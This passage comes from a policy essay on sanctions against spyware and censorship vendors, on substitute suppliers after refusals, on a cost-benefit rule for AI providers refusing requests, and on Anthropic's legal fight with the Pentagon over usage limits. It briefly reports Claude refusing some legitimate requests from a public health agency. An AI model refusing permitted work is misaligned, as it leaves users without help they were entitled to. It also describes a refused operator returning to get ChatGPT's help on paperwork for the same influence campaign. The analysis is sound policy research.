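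However, the listing may not have caused every exit. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) dates Sandvine's departure from Pakistan to 2023, before the listing, and finds that China's Geedge Networks supplied the replacement.

### Whether anyone checked

Sandvine emerged from its restructuring in March 2025 as AppLogic Networks. In January 2026, AppLogic announced that Sandvine had completed its exit from more than 20 non-democracies on the last day of 2025, as promised.

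In Access Now's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom*, Access Now and ten other organisations and news outlets asked in February for documents proving Sandvine's exit from Egypt and an account of any equipment left behind. They pointed out that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites. Sandvine's equipment may not be responsible, because Egypt could have bought a replacement, but the continued blocking is a good reason to ask.

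AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that neither it nor Sandvine did business in Egypt or owned any hardware there. The reply does not address the most important possibility, that Egyptian internet providers own and still use the equipment they bought. Without support and updates, the devices should become less useful over time, but some functions might keep working for years. The company did not say whether it had disabled them.

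AppLogic also said that Sandvine had sent the US government periodic reports on its compliance, including one on the completed exits. Those reports are the closest thing to verification, but the company supplied the information in them and the government has not published its assessment. AppLogic named no independent auditor who had checked the exits.

Some of the other promises are easier to confirm. The company has a new chief executive, a new name and a compliance officer who answers letters from its critics. It reported its first donation, which its rules required to be at least the larger of $25,000 or 1% of annual profits. It did not name the recipient, so Egyptian journalists whose websites its technology had helped block could not tell whether any of the money went to people like them.

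In November 2026, after a year as an observer, AppLogic became a full member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a group of companies, academics, investors and rights groups. GNI's director praised the company for engaging openly with members, according to Legorreta (2026), in *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency*. The year as an observer does not verify what is running on Egyptian networks, but GNI has independent assessors review its member companies periodically, so an outside check may eventually follow.

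Researchers could test Egyptian connections again to see whether the old devices still interfere with traffic. Citizen Lab and the Egyptian group Masaar traced earlier interference to Sandvine by studying network traffic, without the company's cooperation. AppLogic also says that, where possible, its products now leave visible marks in traffic when they redirect a user. If the tests showed that the interference had stopped, that would be better evidence than another letter from the company. If it had not stopped, the US government should examine why it accepted the exit as complete.

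The penalty on Sandvine partly succeeded. It very probably made the company drop customers it would otherwise have kept, and that alone distinguishes Sandvine from NSO and Intellexa. It is still unknown whether people in Egypt can read more websites or face less surveillance as a result. Other vendors have taken some of Sandvine's business. The Russian company VAS Experts announced in September 2026 that it had replaced Sandvine at an Asian operator with three million subscribers, according to CNews' *VAS Experts заместила американскую Sandvine в сети оператора связи из Азии* (2026).

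### WhatsApp's suit against NSO

In October 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO in a federal court in California without waiting for a government to act. NSO had used WhatsApp's servers that spring to target about 1,400 users with Pegasus. WhatsApp relied on federal and Californian laws against hacking and on its own terms of service. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. The courts rejected this argument, but it delayed the case for years.

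Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In October Hamilton ruled the punitive award excessive and cut it to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The reduced award was nine times the compensation.

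The total of about $4.4 million is roughly $3,100 for each person targeted. It is less than a tenth of the $57 million in revenue that NSO said it lost by dropping customers in 2022 and 2023, so a vendor could treat it as an ordinary business expense. The original award would have been much harder to pay.

At the same time, Hamilton issued a permanent injunction barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. This was potentially a much heavier penalty than the damages, because spyware needs a way to reach its targets and WhatsApp is on an enormous number of phones. NSO appealed, arguing that the injunction threatened its existence. The company had an interest in exaggerating, but it seems to have worried more about losing access to a platform than about the damages.

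The order has been difficult to enforce. In June 2026, *WhatsApp says spyware maker NSO Group is still targeting its users* (Bell, 2026) reported new accusations from WhatsApp, which asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court. An investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, said he had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing, including registration patterns and connections to infrastructure that Meta knew NSO controlled.

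In *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, Smalley (2026) reports that Hamilton refused the request on 16 October. Contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", and WhatsApp had relied on this one investigator's statement. It withheld details of how he found the accounts because it feared that disclosing its methods would help spyware companies avoid detection. Hamilton called this choice a calculated risk. Her decision means that WhatsApp failed to prove a violation, so NSO may still have violated the order.

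Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 for much the same reason. WhatsApp had already won the main case, so Natalia Krapiva of Access Now overstated the problem when she warned that demanding such disclosures would bring "complete impunity for the spyware industry". But a company that relies on secret detection methods will often struggle to prove a second offence in court. An independent technical expert could examine the evidence confidentially for the judge, although NSO would still need a fair chance to answer it.

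### Sanctions on influence contractors

Governments have also sanctioned companies that run influence operations. The best known is the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that worked for the Russian government on a campaign known as Doppelganger. From 2022, the campaign published fake articles on copies of the websites of real news outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*.

The EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023, and the US Treasury sanctioned it and its founder, Ilya Gambashidze, in March 2024. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains that it linked to the campaign, and Britain imposed its own sanctions that October.

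The campaign continued on new domains. This is unsurprising, because a domain costs a few dollars and the agency's main customer was the Russian state, which pays in roubles and doesn't need American banks to process the payment. Documents leaked from the agency in 2024 suggested that its staff even cited Western exposure of their work as proof of its impact when reporting to their sponsors. Sanctions may have made it harder to hire foreign services and staff, but there is little sign that they changed what the agency did.

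### Comparing the cases

The last column gives the most recent known position, with its date where it may since have changed.

| Case | Act alleged | Legal basis | Time from act to penalty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinFisher | Unlicensed sale to Turkey, 2015 | German foreign trade law | 8 years to charges | Insolvent since 2022; four former managers charged in 2023 |
| Amesys | Monitoring system for Libya, 2007 | French law on complicity in torture | 14 years to charges | Executives charged in 2021 |
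| Nexa | Monitoring system for Egypt, 2014 | French law on complicity in torture | 7 years to charges | Charges reportedly annulled on appeal |
| Predator in Greece | Phone hacking, about 2021 | Greek law on secrecy of communications | About 5 years to convictions | Sentences suspended pending appeal; civil claims pending |
| NSO and Candiru | Spyware used against journalists and others | US export rules | About 2 years from the WhatsApp attacks | NSO still listed in June 2026 |
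| Intellexa | Spyware used against journalists and others | US export rules and financial sanctions | About 2 years from the Greek hacking | Still active in late 2025; sanctions lifted on three people |
| Sandvine | Censorship technology for Egypt | US export rules | About 6 years from the first public findings | Removed in October 2024; exits not independently audited |
| WhatsApp v. NSO | Attacks on 1,400 users, 2019 | Hacking laws and terms of service | 6 years to the verdict | $4.4 million award; injunction; contempt request refused in October 2026 |
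| Social Design Agency | Fake news websites, from 2022 | EU, US and British sanctions | 1 to 2 years | Campaign continued on new domains |

### Dependence and a way back

Sandvine may have responded as it did because it depended on the country that punished it. Its components, many of its customers, its owners and some of its stock were in the United States. The Social Design Agency needed almost nothing from the West and carried on. NSO and Intellexa fall between the two. They could replace many American goods but had more trouble replacing investors, banks and access to the phones and apps that their products attack.

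This explanation fits the cases fairly well, but dependence alone does not produce reform. A dependent company may instead collapse, as FinFisher did because of Germany's investigation, or look for friendlier owners. NSO suffered from the listing but offered nothing comparable to Sandvine's withdrawal.

The second explanation is that Sandvine believed it could get off the list. According to *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department's Entity List*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Sandvine hired the firm to identify changes to the business and argue its case to officials. Sandvine worked out its promises in consultation with the Commerce and State Departments, and it was removed from the list about a month after publishing them. If officials had told Sandvine the listing was permanent, it would have had much less reason to give up 45% of its revenue.

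The same case also shows the risk of delisting a company for promising to change, which gives it less reason to follow through. The Bureau could have kept Sandvine listed until it had left Egypt, while granting licences for the parts it needed to serve customers in democracies. That might have kept pressure on the firm without bankrupting it, although its lenders might have refused to wait.

Sandvine had both conditions, so its case cannot show which mattered more. Unlike spyware vendors, it also had a large legitimate market, and could still sell traffic management to telephone companies after leaving the non-democracies. A firm that sells only covert phone hacking to governments has no such market, so a demand to stop serving abusive agencies may threaten most of its income. Sandvine's legitimate market may explain its reform better than either the parts it needed or the lawyers it hired.

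A useful test would be the case of a spyware vendor that depends heavily on American suppliers and receives clear written conditions for getting the penalties lifted. The case for penalties would be much stronger if the vendor met those conditions and independent researchers then found fewer victims. If it instead changed its name and found new suppliers, Sandvine would look like a special case.

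### What an AI provider can copy

An AI provider has none of a state's powers to punish, but it can cut off service at once. The WhatsApp verdict came six years after the attack on its users, whereas Anthropic banned the vendor profiling people in Iran and the Persian Gulf while the project was still a pilot. A provider also does not have to meet the standard of proof that WhatsApp's contempt request failed to meet, so it can act quickly but is more likely to make mistakes.

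How much a ban hurts depends on what the customer stands to lose. The operator in Bangladesh with 29 accounts could replace a banned account in minutes. A software company that has built a model into its main product might need months to switch, and it has contracts and a reputation to protect. Its position is much like Sandvine's, so the threat of losing access may well change its behaviour.

Suppose a company uses a model to sell customer analytics to shops, and the model's provider discovers that one team is adapting the product to track protesters for a foreign police force. The provider could suspend the whole company and restore access only if the company ended the police contract, deleted the code, explained who approved the work and agreed to closer monitoring for a year. The company would have a reason to cooperate, because meeting these conditions would restore service to the shops.

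The provider should check the important conditions before it restores access, which the US government failed to do with Sandvine and Egypt. The provider can verify some of them better than officials could, because it can see whether the same work resumes on its own servers. It cannot see whether the police kept a copy of the code or whether the team moved to an open-weight model, so it would need an outside auditor or have to accept some uncertainty there.

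A path to reinstatement makes less sense for a secret police unit whose ordinary work is persecuting critics. The unit has no legitimate business with the provider to protect, and its promise to behave would mean very little. The provider should keep the ban in place unless independent evidence shows that the unit itself has changed. Users banned by mistake need a prompt appeal to a person who can reverse the decision without asking them to reform.

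Providers can also make their penalties heavier by working together. Microsoft, Zoom and Salesforce each made Sandvine's original listing more damaging when they dropped the company. AI companies already exchange some information about influence operations, and losing several models at once hurts a contractor more than losing a single account. But a shared blacklist would also spread any mistake, so each company should look at the evidence before it closes an account.

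A provider could also sue for breach of its terms of service, as WhatsApp did. A lawsuit is worth considering against a well-funded vendor in a country whose courts can enforce a judgment, especially if the vendor keeps coming back under new names. Against a freelancer in another country, the provider would spend years, and perhaps reveal how it detects abuse, to win damages it could never collect. It would usually do better to improve its detection and close the next account sooner.

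## Whether refusal prevents harm or sends users to another supplier

A customer who loses one supplier may find another or build the tool itself. The good a refusal does depends largely on how easily the customer can do this. A vendor's refusal protects almost nobody if a ministry can get equally good spyware elsewhere within a month, but some journalists and activists escape surveillance if the replacement arrives late, costs much more or works badly. Spyware buyers have had decades to find ways around refusals, while AI companies have published very few cases showing what refused users did next.

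### Spyware vendors and their intermediaries

A government that one spyware vendor turns away has dozens of others to try. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (Roberts, Herr and colleagues, 2024), the Atlantic Council's first map of the spyware market, lists 435 entities in 42 countries. Of these, 49 were vendors, and the rest were mainly investors, suppliers, holding companies and individuals connected with them. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extends the map to 2024 and lists 561 entities in 46 countries. The market grew more slowly than these totals suggest, because only 43 of the 130 additions began in 2024, and only four of the 130 were vendors.

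Some vendors make themselves hard to track by changing their names. Candiru changed its name four times in nine years and is now Saito Tech. The parent company of Appin Security Group, an Indian vendor, was successively called Mobile Online Order Management, Chemieast Engineering and Sunkissed Organic Farms. A parts supplier that searched a blacklist for Sunkissed Organic Farms would have had little reason to suspect spyware. However, only 14% of the vendors in the first map had changed their names.

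QuaDream reached European customers through a supplier it set up in Cyprus in 2017, and Intellexa's founder also used Cyprus to reach the EU market. Cyprus is the only EU country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, although EU export law applies there. Israel, where more of the mapped companies are based than almost anywhere else, also has export controls without being a member. So membership matters less than how a government decides on licences.

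When a direct sale is impossible, an intermediary can often arrange an indirect one. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) reports that Bangladesh, which bans trade with Israel, bought Israeli-made surveillance technology in 2018 through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it obtained Intellexa technology through a chain that included Intellexa's own reseller and a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands. Intermediaries tend to raise prices, so a buyer that vendors refuse to deal with directly may still get the product at a higher price. The increase has a real but small effect on a government with a large security budget.

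A spyware vendor that relocates or renames itself can still fail. Equus Technologies, an Israeli company, began losing customers after Google exposed its spyware in 2017. It renamed itself MerlinX, and another company bought it in 2021. QuaDream reportedly decided to close in 2023 after Citizen Lab published an analysis of its tools. Publicity seems to have hurt both companies, but neither case shows whether their customers went without spyware afterwards.

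### Chinese exports of face recognition

China is also outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its companies sell a lot of surveillance technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in face recognition and related AI from 2008 to 2021. The deals come from the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report and from further searches of company websites and news coverage. Software extracted the seller's country, the buyer's country and the year, and research assistants checked the results. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

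China exports large amounts of many products, so these totals do not show that it specialises in surveillance. The researchers therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and genomic equipment. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one sold each type of product to the other, adjusting for distance and the size of both economies. China was no more likely than other exporters to sell the other products, but its relative likelihood of selling surveillance AI was 47 percentage points higher.

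They then sorted the buyer countries by a standard democracy score. Relative to its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases had not been rising before the unrest began, which suggests the unrest led to the purchases. These imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, though the technology may not have caused it.

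The study covers only publicly disclosed deals, and it counts deals rather than cameras. It also does not track governments that a Western company had refused, so it cannot show how many of them turned to China. But it does show that many suppliers were available. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the data made 8.5 deals, including 2.2 with China and 0.8 with the United States. Most deals were therefore with companies from other countries, so a ministry refused by both American and Chinese vendors could still get offers elsewhere.

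The finding about unrest is another reason to value delay. A vendor that refuses to sell during protests could do some good even if a competitor delivers the following year.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The best evidence about a refused AI user comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia.

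The user had already worked out six elements:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
- complaining to Japanese politicians about her position on immigration, from email accounts that posed as foreign residents
- stirring up anger about the cost of living through fake accounts and local internet users
- accusing her of far-right sympathies
- directing anger at American tariffs to distract from relations with China
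- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped for a while. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five elements and left out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags.

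OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtags and found one, meaning "right-wing symbiont", in a small number of posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October. In November, accounts posting the same images used a version in more natural Japanese. None of this material appeared to come from ChatGPT, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without it within about two weeks.

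This is a clear case of substitution, but the refusal withheld little, because the user already had the outline and wanted help refining it, which a colleague could have provided. The case is weaker evidence about requests for a skill the user lacks, such as designing a large database.

The user's other reports described one possible substitute, open-weight models that the teams ran on their own computers. The teams mostly used these models in their systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nobody outside the operation knows whether a model or a person finished the Takaichi plan.

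The campaign reached very few people. No copy of its YouTube videos had more than four views by late November, the most popular image on Pixiv had 108, and posts on X typically got no response. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Those removals probably limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did, although OpenAI could count only posts still online.

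Posts that get few views can still do harm, because harassment can work even if only the victim reads it. The same user described operators who had spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. They also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X had restricted his account by the end of November 2025, although OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the reason.

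### Rybar and the size of the audience

Another case in the same OpenAI report helps explain why refusing to write posts may achieve little. OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and six different X accounts published six of them. The most successful post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827.

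Since the posts came from the same prompt, OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write them. Six posts are a small sample, but the conclusion is plausible. Without ChatGPT, Rybar would have had to write or translate its own posts, but it would have kept its audience.

Money would not have been much of an obstacle either. The user also asked for help with commercial plans for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, and a client who can pay that much can hire writers. Refusals probably matter more to an operator with little money and no staff, like the person in Bangladesh who ran 29 Claude accounts, because the model does work that the operator could not afford to hire people to do.

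### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An open-weight model is a particularly good substitute for users who want to hide what they are doing, because its developer cannot read their requests or cut off their access. Users can also retrain the model to stop it refusing. Its main disadvantage is that it is usually less capable than the best closed models, which users can reach only through a provider.

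*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes each open-weight model's score on an index of several tests and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

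Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public tests may therefore overstate how well open-weight models perform. A ministry that wants to use a model on its own messy records should probably expect a gap closer to eight to ten months.

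The gap between open-weight and closed models hardly matters for writing tasks, because an open-weight model only has to be good enough for the task. Several have been good enough for short political posts in a major language for some time. The Chinese operators reportedly experimented with models that were already well behind the best closed ones, and the release of a better model does not make those models any less able to write insults. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work. Sorting thousands of posts by topic or translating them is work of that kind.

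A refusal by the leading providers could cause real delay when a user wants to build a complex surveillance system. Suppose a contractor has to join phone records, camera footage and social media accounts for a whole country. The model has to write a large program whose parts work together, and mistakes in one part can spoil the rest. A model several months behind the leading ones might need much more supervision or produce a system that wrongly matches thousands of people.

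The delay would probably be short, though. If the gap stays near Raschka's figures, open-weight models will match today's best closed models within three to six months. Running them takes a lot of hardware, but a government could get it. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 14 Nvidia H100 chips. A freelancer could rent access to a copy of the model instead.

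Programming is only part of building a surveillance system. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform with Claude needed data on 25 million SIM cards, which no model could have supplied. A government that controls the telephone companies already has this data, which is the hardest part to replace, and it can hire programmers for the rest.

### A rule for comparing the harms

A provider can compare the harm a refusal prevents with its cost to honest users. Under one simple rule, it refuses if

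p(h − q·h′) > (1 − p)c

The terms are:

- **p:** the chance that the user will abuse the help
- **h:** the harm an abuser does with the provider's help
- **q:** the chance that a refused abuser finds a substitute
- **h′:** the harm the abuser does with that substitute
- **c:** the cost of a refusal to an honest user

If the provider helps, the expected harm is p·h. If it refuses, an abuser may still do harm with a substitute, which adds p·q·h′, and an honest user goes without help, which adds (1 − p)c. Refusal is better when the sum of these two terms is less than p·h, and rearranging that inequality gives the rule.

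All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Request | p | h | q | h′ | c | Harm prevented | Cost to honest users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute likely but worse | 0.05 | 100 | 0.8 | 90 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.95 | Refuse |
| Substitute certain and nearly as good | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 95 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | Help |
| The same, but honest users can switch too | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 95 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Refuse |
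| The same as the second row, but abuse is almost certain | 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 95 | 1 | 4.75 | 0.05 | Refuse |

In the first row, refusing an abuser lowers the expected harm only from 100 to 72, because the abuser may find a substitute. Only one user in 20 is an abuser, so refusal prevents an average of 1.4 units of harm per request. Under the rule, the provider should help if the chance of finding a substitute rises above 90%. Providers can rarely estimate that chance well enough to tell 80% from 95%, so the rule gives no firm answer for requests like this one.

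The third row shows where arguments that refusal is futile often go wrong. If an abuser can easily switch to another model, an honest user often can too, and loses only a few minutes to the refusal. Critics who say that refusals are useless because substitutes are everywhere cannot also say that refusals do great damage to honest users, unless those users have particular difficulty switching. Some do; a newspaper, for example, may have a contract with one provider or a rule against sending its sources' documents to an unfamiliar one.

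The last row resembles the Takaichi request. The user had described a covert campaign with fake accounts, so a refusal was very unlikely to turn away an honest person. Refusing was therefore justified even if the user could find a substitute that was only slightly worse. The availability of substitutes is a much stronger argument for helping with ambiguous requests, such as one for a program that maps contacts in a set of phone records, where most of the people asking may be honest.

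### Complicity, precedent and evidence

The rule is based only on what happens to other people, not on whether the provider took part. Suppose a ministry wants a list of a journalist's sources and would certainly get an equally good one from another model. Refusing would then prevent no harm, so under the rule the provider should help if there is any chance that the request is innocent. Most people would reject that conclusion, just as they would still blame a locksmith who opened a door for a kidnapper even if there was another locksmith across the street.

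A provider could deal with this by adding a penalty for taking part in abuse, multiplied by p, to the left side of the rule. In the table's second row, the penalty would have to exceed 14 to change the answer from helping to refusing. No calculation can determine whether 14 is too high. It seems reasonable to set the penalty higher for compiling the list of sources than for fixing a spreadsheet formula that an abuser might use, since compiling the list contributes much more directly to the harm. Without an upper limit on the penalty, the provider would end up refusing almost everybody.

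The rule also treats the chance of finding a substitute as fixed, although it depends partly on what other providers decide. Suppose only three companies offer models that can build a certain tracking system well. If each assumes that the other two will help, its case matches the second row, so it helps. If all three refuse, the ministry has to use something worse, and the companies' case may match the first row, where refusing is right. So a company's refusal can do more good if it leads others to refuse. Developers of open-weight models have mostly not followed such refusals, so this argument applies only to tasks that their models still do badly.

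Finally, a provider may learn something by continuing to watch a user. OpenAI knew that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead because the user came back with a status report. If it had closed the account in mid-October, it would probably have missed the report, the hashtags and the descriptions of how operators harassed dissidents abroad. A provider can refuse a request without banning the user, so this benefit is a reason to delay the ban but doesn't justify helping with the plan.

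Delay also causes harm. The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on the wider harassment of dissidents, which made the unit's work a little easier, and people like Hui Bo remained targets in the meantime. If a provider deliberately leaves such an account open, a named employee should approve it for a fixed period, and the model should stop helping with anything connected to the campaign, including its paperwork. The provider should also warn the people and platforms under attack as soon as it can identify them, even if that alerts the user.

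## When the customer is the company's own government or an ally

OpenAI lost little by refusing to help a Chinese official harass a Japanese politician, but a provider that refuses its own government may lose contracts and may face penalties meant for saboteurs, as Anthropic did in 2026. Export controls offer little guidance on such refusals because they govern sales abroad. Even for those sales, licensing officials tend to treat friendly governments as safe buyers, although some of the best-documented spyware abuse happened inside democracies.

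### Pegasus inside the European Union

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware in March 2022. NSO told the committee that it had sold Pegasus to agencies in 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts with two of them. The committee finished its report in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted recommendations in June by 411 votes to 97.

The committee found that Hungary's government had used spyware as part of a campaign to destroy media freedom, and that Poland's had built a system for watching its opponents in order to stay in power. It saw opportunistic use in Greece for political and financial gain. It judged that Spain had independent courts and sufficient safeguards, but it still had questions. Citizen Lab had identified at least 65 targets connected with Catalonia, while the Spanish authorities acknowledged surveilling only 18 people,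 with court approval.

Poland also required court approval, but the judges reportedly did not know that the agencies would use Pegasus, so they may have thought they were approving an ordinary wiretap. Poland's prosecutor general, serving under a new government, reported in 2024 that agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. An AI provider that asked a Polish agency for a court order in those years might well have received a genuine one.

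The Parliament wanted to allow spyware only in countries that had investigated past abuse, brought their laws into line with European court rulings, involved the EU police agency Europol in investigations and withdrawn improper export licences. It did not call for a ban, and its recommendations did not bind member states, which closely guard their control over national security.

### The American spyware order and Paragon

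In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which restricts federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. Agencies may not operationally use a product that poses a significant security risk to the US government or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. Sales to governments that spy on journalists and dissidents count against a vendor. Whether an agency may use a product therefore depends largely on what foreigners do with it, while other laws govern the agency's own conduct.

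In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli-founded company whose Graphite spyware can read encrypted messages on a phone. The White House paused the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with the order.

During the pause, WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including an Italian journalist and activists who rescue migrants at sea. Paragon, which had presented itself as a more responsible vendor that sold to democracies, ended its Italian contracts. An Italian parliamentary committee later found that the intelligence services had monitored the activists lawfully but found no evidence that they had targeted the journalist.

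The Trump administration did not revoke Biden's order on taking office, and on 30 August 2025 ICE lifted the pause. ICE did not publicly explain how Paragon passed the order's test after the Italian affair. An American private equity firm had bought Paragon by then, which may have eased concerns about foreign control but did not protect the people ICE might target.

### The two uses Anthropic would not accept

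The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, separating the undisputed facts from the arguments. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and launch a strike by itself.

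In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that the law lagged behind AI and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

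Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon and Anthropic probably meant different things by surveillance, since profiling Americans from the commercial data that the department buys might be legal. If they had meant the same thing, Anthropic's ban should not have restricted anything the Pentagon wanted to do.

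On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

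Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Contract talks continued, and on 4 March Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

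### The Pentagon's case

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time when it needed an exception to one of the two bans. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in one operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

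Some of this did not hold up in court. The Pentagon tests each model before installing it, and Anthropic cannot inspect, change or switch off a model on the department's systems. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

But a model can fail its users even when its maker doesn't interfere. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, but a unit under fire can't wait for a fix as a public health agency usually can. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, stresses this operational uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). It is a sound reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch.

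Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing the two bans. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to profile thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from press reports. Michael therefore exaggerated when he wrote that Anthropic sought an "operational veto". But the lack of access also weakens Anthropic's own position, because the bans gave Americans less protection than they might have assumed.

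### The rulings of August and September

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The California court ruled on 27 August, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Issue | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the statute covers | "an adversary" | "any person" |
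| Whether Anthropic was a risk | No evidence that it would sabotage its models | Its restrictions left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed |
| Reason for the penalty | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

The conflict arises partly because one statute refers to an adversary and the other to a person. A company that openly insists on contract terms is certainly a person, but it does not look much like an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, relied on restrictions that Anthropic admits it builds into Claude and that had stopped the model from doing work for government users.

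The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, a question that depends less on the wording of the statutes. Judge Rita Lin, in California, pointed out that the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years and had praised Claude. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, while Katsas held that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential.

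Lin's explanation fits the broad bans of 27 February better than Katsas's. A worry about software in weapons systems cannot explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Katsas's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision his court reviewed, which was to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain.

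Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

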